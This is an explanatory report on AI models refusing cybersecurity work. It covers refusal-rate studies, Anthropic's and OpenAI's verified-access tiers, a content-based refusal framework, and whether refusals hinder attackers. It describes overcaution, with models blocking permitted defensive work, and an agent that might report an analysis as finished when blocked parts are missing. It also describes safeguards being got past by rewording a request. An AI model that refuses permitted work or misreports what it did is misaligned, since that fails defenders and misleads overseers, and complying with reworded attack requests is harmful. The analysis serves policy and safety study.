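Not every request was plainly defensive. In the paper's example of a rewritten prompt, a student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team for a competition. The exercise is legitimate, but the tool would work equally well for an intruder. Anthropic's later scheme classifies password attacks as high-risk dual use.

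### How reliable the refusal counts are

Three of the researchers checked the automatic detector by reading 200 replies. The detector had marked 50% of these as refusals, and the researchers marked 35%. If the same ratio holds for all the replies, the true overall refusal rate is about 8.5%, which is 0.7 times the detector's 12.2%.

It may not hold. The paper describes the 200 replies as a random sample, yet the detector flagged half of them and only 12.2% of the full set. Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference, so the researchers may have deliberately picked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, which would change the correction. The detector and the readers agreed on 80% of the replies, which means 65 of the 100 flagged replies and 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were real refusals. Applying those rates to the full set gives 12.2% × 0.65 + 87.8% × 0.05, or about 12%, so the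 detector's two kinds of error would roughly cancel out.

Even so, the rates for particular tasks could be quite inaccurate. The detector counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list that included "potentially malicious" and "potentially dangerous". Either phrase could easily appear in a helpful reply, such as an explanation of a suspicious script or advice on securing a server. Such false positives are probably most common in malware analysis and system hardening, the two tasks with the highest refusal rates. Their rates of 34.3% and 43.8% are therefore probably too high, but finding out by how much would require rereading the replies.

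All the prompts came from defenders, so the study measures how often models refuse defenders but not how often they help attackers. A model that answered every question, including an attacker's, would have had a perfect score. The researchers also describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result, so the study does not show how much the refusals hindered the students.

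### From 2024 models to 2026 filters

All three models date from 2024, and providers have since changed how they block requests. The study looked for refusals in the model's own words and would miss many blocks by a separate classifier, so repeating it on Fable 5 would require counting errors and fallbacks as well. The 2024 rates could be too high for today's models, which seldom refuse on their own, or too low for systems with a wide safety margin. Hugging Face's "large part" suggests a high rate for raw attack logs in July 2026, but it is one company's description of one job.

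Campbell and colleagues were especially concerned about defensive agents, because a person can rephrase a blocked question while an agent may fail without anyone noticing. At Hugging Face, people noticed and changed the model. An agent running overnight at a smaller company might instead report its analysis as finished even though the blocked parts are missing.

The 2024 results suggest that refusals may not fall, and could even rise, when developers of such agents state in the model's instructions that it is authorised to analyse threats. Anyone can type such a statement, so it is reasonable for a model to give it little weight. Campbell argues that the surrounding system should instead signal authorisation to the model in a way that an attacker could not copy just by writing a prompt.

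## Verified access, and whether refusals hinder attackers

Under verified access, Anthropic and OpenAI check the customer once, outside the conversation, because a prompt cannot prove who wrote it. This comes close to the signal Campbell asked for, since an attacker cannot fake an approved account by typing a sentence, although they can still steal or buy one.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 6, 2026, and now has three. Each level covers Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later versions of those models. None covers Fable, but verified users can use Mythos, its counterpart with fewer safeguards.

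| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response; malware analysis; triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Penetration testing; red teaming; exploit development; building attack tools | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
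| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity or business registration; a description of the work | Also proof of offensive work, such as an accreditation or testers' certificates | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access still blocks |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, but running late because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

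Defense Access mostly unlocks work that Anthropic had already classified as benign in its July scheme. A malware analyst therefore has to show identification to get reliable help with work the policy allows everyone to do. Teams that plan ahead can easily wait two days for access, but that is far too long for a team that applies after finding an intruder.

Red Team Access is the bigger concession, since it opens much of the high-risk dual-use category. It may also open part of the prohibited category. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, but this list is shorter than July's and omits writing malware and evading antivirus software. But the general usage policy still applies in full, so a red team may have to try a request to learn whether it is allowed.

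Applicants must also attest that they use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days. The rules for Defense Access tighten again on December 15. Anthropic keeps enrolled customers' data to monitor for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. This data retention would deter a company like Crowdfense, which keeps unpublished flaws away from outside services.

Criminal interest in verified-access accounts gives providers a reason to be strict. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a security company's review of criminal forums, describes a user who advertised such accounts at prices that rose from $140 to $600. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not fully verify these claims, and the offers may be scams, but several people asked how to get the accounts.

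### Three applicants

Individuals, such as a bug bounty hunter who works alone, can apply only for Defense Access, for which they need a paid plan, a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. Independent bounty research counts as internal use, so it requires no further approval. The hunter can then ask Claude to validate a suspected flaw but not to develop an exploit, which requires Red Team Access. The two tasks are hard to tell apart. If Anley is right that testers often have to exploit a bug to confirm that it is dangerous, the hunter will sometimes lack Claude's help with the step that earns the bounty.

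In theory, the hunter could get further by registering a company. Anthropic accepts applications for Red Team Access from testing firms with a recent CVE credit, which means the public catalogue of known flaws names the firm as a finder. But the credit must be in the firm's name, and a hunter who has always worked alone probably has credits only in their own name.

A two-person testing firm can apply for Red Team Access directly. If it has no CVE credit, accreditation or similar proof, it must meet all the conditions that Anthropic sets for smaller firms:

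- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates, which here means both of them
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A new firm fails the first condition, however good its testers are.

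Even then, the tier covers only work on the firm's own systems, which is of little use to penetration testers, who test other companies' networks. For client work, the firm needs a separate approval as a "managed service". Its staff must run the model and review everything they hand over, and the client may never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. If both reviews finished on target and ran one after the other, the firm would wait about three weeks. It could use Defense Access in the meantime if it qualified.

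The third applicant makes a testing tool whose customers type their own instructions to the model. Anthropic calls this an unconstrained product and doesn't yet accept applications for it. It accepts "constrained" products, but only for defensive work and only if customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. A tool for attack testing would therefore be ineligible even without the prompt box. The maker could seek Red Team Access to develop the tool in-house, but the version it sells would have to run on a model with ordinary filters or on an open-weight one. Anthropic can remove a company from the programme for serving customers without approval.

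### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the scheme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less security work. It argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that objective checks, such as identity verification, should decide who gets more access.

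In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber and compared its access levels in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). According to the comparison, a user without special access who asked GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web framework, was blocked or offered defensive alternatives, while a verified user got the exploit. When the verified user then asked to run it against a live site, GPT-5.5 declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and compromised a test service. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not much more capable.

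OpenAI has since made the scheme part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported the new access tiers in August. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, and gives access to the specialised Cyber models. An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, according to OpenAI. Red is for organisations, though OpenAI makes a few exceptions, for which it doesn't take applications.

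The bug bounty hunter therefore fares much the same at both companies, except that Anthropic's Defense Access includes its newest models. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users and relaxes them only under Red. OpenAI also bars customers from building Daybreak access into products for others. It has a separate partner programme for managed services and for products that use the model within a "bounded" workflow, a condition similar to Anthropic's distinction between constrained and unconstrained products.

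Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work, and OpenAI says that some safeguards can remain even with Daybreak Red. Some blocks after approval occur because the access has not been switched on. An administrator has to do this on many of both companies' products, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user also has to turn on a toggle.

### Judging the request instead of the person

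A provider could instead look more carefully at what a request would accomplish. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each request on five parameters while ignoring the user's stated purpose. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, an AI security company. They found that three leading models refused one request to copy credentials out of cloud storage and delete the logs, but complied with another that asked for the same actions and differed only in its introductory wording.

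Their framework also separates requests that other classifications group together. In the example below, one user wants software to load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts, and another wants a script to run whenever someone logs into Windows. Three standard attack classifications label both requests as attempts to keep access to a system.

| Parameter | What it measures | Cisco device | Windows |
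|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Expected harm if the user is an attacker | Medium | Low |
| Technical complexity | Expertise the answer demonstrates | Expert (10 or more years) | Apprentice (1–3 years) |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Negligible | Negligible |
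| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask | Quite uncommon | Quite common |

The Windows request is for something administrators do all the time, and antivirus software would probably catch an abuse of it. The Cisco request is rarer and harder, and defenders have fewer ways to detect an intruder on that device. A provider could reasonably answer the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

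The provider still has to choose a rule for turning scores into decisions. Linder and colleagues' strictest sample rule allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse both requests in the table. The experts scored a request to review a company's internet-address settings and suggest safer ones as medium risk, so the rule would refuse that too. The researchers call this rule overly restrictive. Their experts disagreed about some scores, and the paper leaves open how a provider would score millions of requests automatically.

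Scoring the content could help malware analysts and incident responders, whose requests have an obvious defensive benefit. It does much less for exploit developers. In the paper's examples, a request to scan private code for flaws contributes minimally to an attack, but adding "write an exploit for them" makes the contribution meaningful, whoever is asking. Linder and colleagues suggest combining the framework with verification, so that a request with the same score could be refused for an anonymous user but answered for a verified one. Anthropic's four categories and three tiers already work roughly this way, though with coarser judgements about content.

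### The argument that attackers lose nothing

Many practitioners think the arrangement is misguided because it restrains the wrong people. Becker said so in April. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) uses that term for the time analysts lose when a filter blocks legitimate work, and says that "the adversary pays none of this penalty". In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that strong security capabilities should be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

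For refusals to burden only defenders, attackers must have access to models that don't refuse, those models must be good enough for their purposes, and attackers must use them.

There is little doubt that attackers can get models that will help them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used in July, and found that its safeguards allow help with exploit development. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive security tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anyone who downloads such a model can also modify it, and its maker cannot withdraw that copy.

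### How far behind open-weight models are

It is harder to tell whether these models are good enough. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, before Anthropic released Fable 5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

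A half-year gap between models can make a large difference on a hard task. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 below Claude Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, and Opus 4.8 produced a tenth as many full exploits as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's Firefox test. An attacker who had to use GLM-5.2 in June would probably have given up a great deal of exploit-writing ability.

By late October the same attacker was better off. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases from the browser's own security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000 to make and needed a single click from the victim. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look, but it still lets an attacker hit people before they update.

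For ordinary break-ins, the gap may not matter. Lawfare argued in June that "workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore". In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. An intruder who relies on old software and stolen passwords does not need the best model. The practitioners' argument is therefore strong for common attacks but much weaker for the discovery of new flaws, where Anthropic says Fable's abilities stand out.

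### What attackers choose

Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. ReliaQuest's reading of criminal forums supports this. *AI Is Making Existing Cyberattacks Faster, Cheaper and Harder to Detect* (ReliaQuest, 2026) reports a shift towards open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Criminals accept weaker performance in return for privacy and for sessions that no provider can cut off. Cut-off sessions also annoyed exploit developers using Claude Code in April.

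Other evidence suggests the opposite. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that criminals were investing in self-hosted models but that commercial ones remained more productive. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require expertise and computing power.

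The evidence hardest to reconcile with Cisco Talos's argument comes from its own research. Three weeks before the essay on the safety penalty appeared, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) described a Talos study of AI records that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. These hackers mostly used closed models, some apparently through compromised company accounts. The sample is skewed, because many of the records came from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and because it includes only people careless enough to expose their records, so it would miss a careful attacker with a private model. Forum posts are skewed too, because people satisfied with Claude have less reason to complain about it.

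State-linked attackers have also used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign, which Anthropic called GTG-1002. The group presumably had the means to run its own model but still chose a service whose provider could monitor its activity. Linder and colleagues treat the case as a failure of safeguards that evaluate each prompt separately, because requests that look minor individually can add up to an attack.

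The NCSC's November report suggests that attackers now use both open and closed models. It attributed their lower costs largely to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers would have little reason to buy from resellers if they saw no benefit in closed models.

### What a refusal costs an attacker

Attackers' continued use of Claude and ChatGPT shows that they value closed models, but also that the safeguards often fail to stop them. Lawfare described a hacker who used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one usage-policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, which is so few that they would barely hinder an attacker. Those models predate Fable 5 and its wide safety margin, so the case is weak evidence about the stricter filters that practitioners now complain about.

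In a forum post cited by ReliaQuest, a criminal comparing GPT-5.5 with Fable 5 wrote that even the smartest model is useless if its restrictions hold. ReliaQuest concluded that "guardrails still matter" because pushing criminals onto weaker or less reliable models lowers the quality of their attacks. Saxe's reasoning partly supports this conclusion. If attackers avoid closed models because providers monitor and block them, then enforcement hinders them to some extent. He objects to blocking requests in advance, for everyone, when a provider could watch for abuse and act on it. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he also counts rerouting security questions to weaker models among the measures that make it harder for startups and independent researchers to innovate on behalf of defenders.

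The claim that attackers lose nothing is too strong, and the better question is whether refusals hinder attackers enough to justify hindering defenders. CEPA's *Cybersecurity*, which presents a policy institute's version of the practitioners' argument, holds that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers. A six-month delay could be very useful if defenders spent it using the better model to find and fix flaws, but much less useful if the filters block them too. The case for strict public filters therefore depends on how well verified access works and how many defenders are in the same position as the two-person firm.

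Saxe expects defenders to come out ahead if both sides can use AI without restrictions. Defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it, whereas a skilled team of attackers could already break into almost any company without AI. David Chismon of the NCSC was less hopeful in September, warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If Chismon is right, removing every refusal would not by itself give defenders the lead Saxe expects.

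### Cisco Talos's alternatives

Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to arrange an alternative before an emergency. It also calls for "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation rather than its supplier decides what its AI may do. Under this proposal, each organisation would keep safeguards but set its own.

The most direct way to avoid a provider's filters is to run an open-weight model on one's own hardware. No outside provider can block a request, and the data stays in-house. But graphics processors are expensive and can take months to obtain, and few security teams employ people who can run a large model. A team can instead run its chosen model on a hosting company's machines, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared machines can bring back both the filters and the data-sharing concerns.

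A cheaper option is to keep a leading cloud model for most work and automatically send whatever it refuses to a smaller, unrestricted model. This resembles Anthropic's own fallback to Opus 4.8, except that the second model has no outside filter. Talos describes the result as a guaranteed response, but the response may not be good, since the requests that reach the smaller model will often be the hardest, such as working out what an unfamiliar exploit does. The team also has to maintain two systems and make sure that both interpret requests the same way.

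Talos's most speculative proposal is for companies in one industry to fund a shared model, much as they already share information about threats. This could suit small firms that can't afford their own hardware. But the members, who compete with each other, would have to agree on who may use the model and for what, and so would face the same dispute over exploits and authorisation. They would also all need the same machines at once if an attack hit the whole industry.
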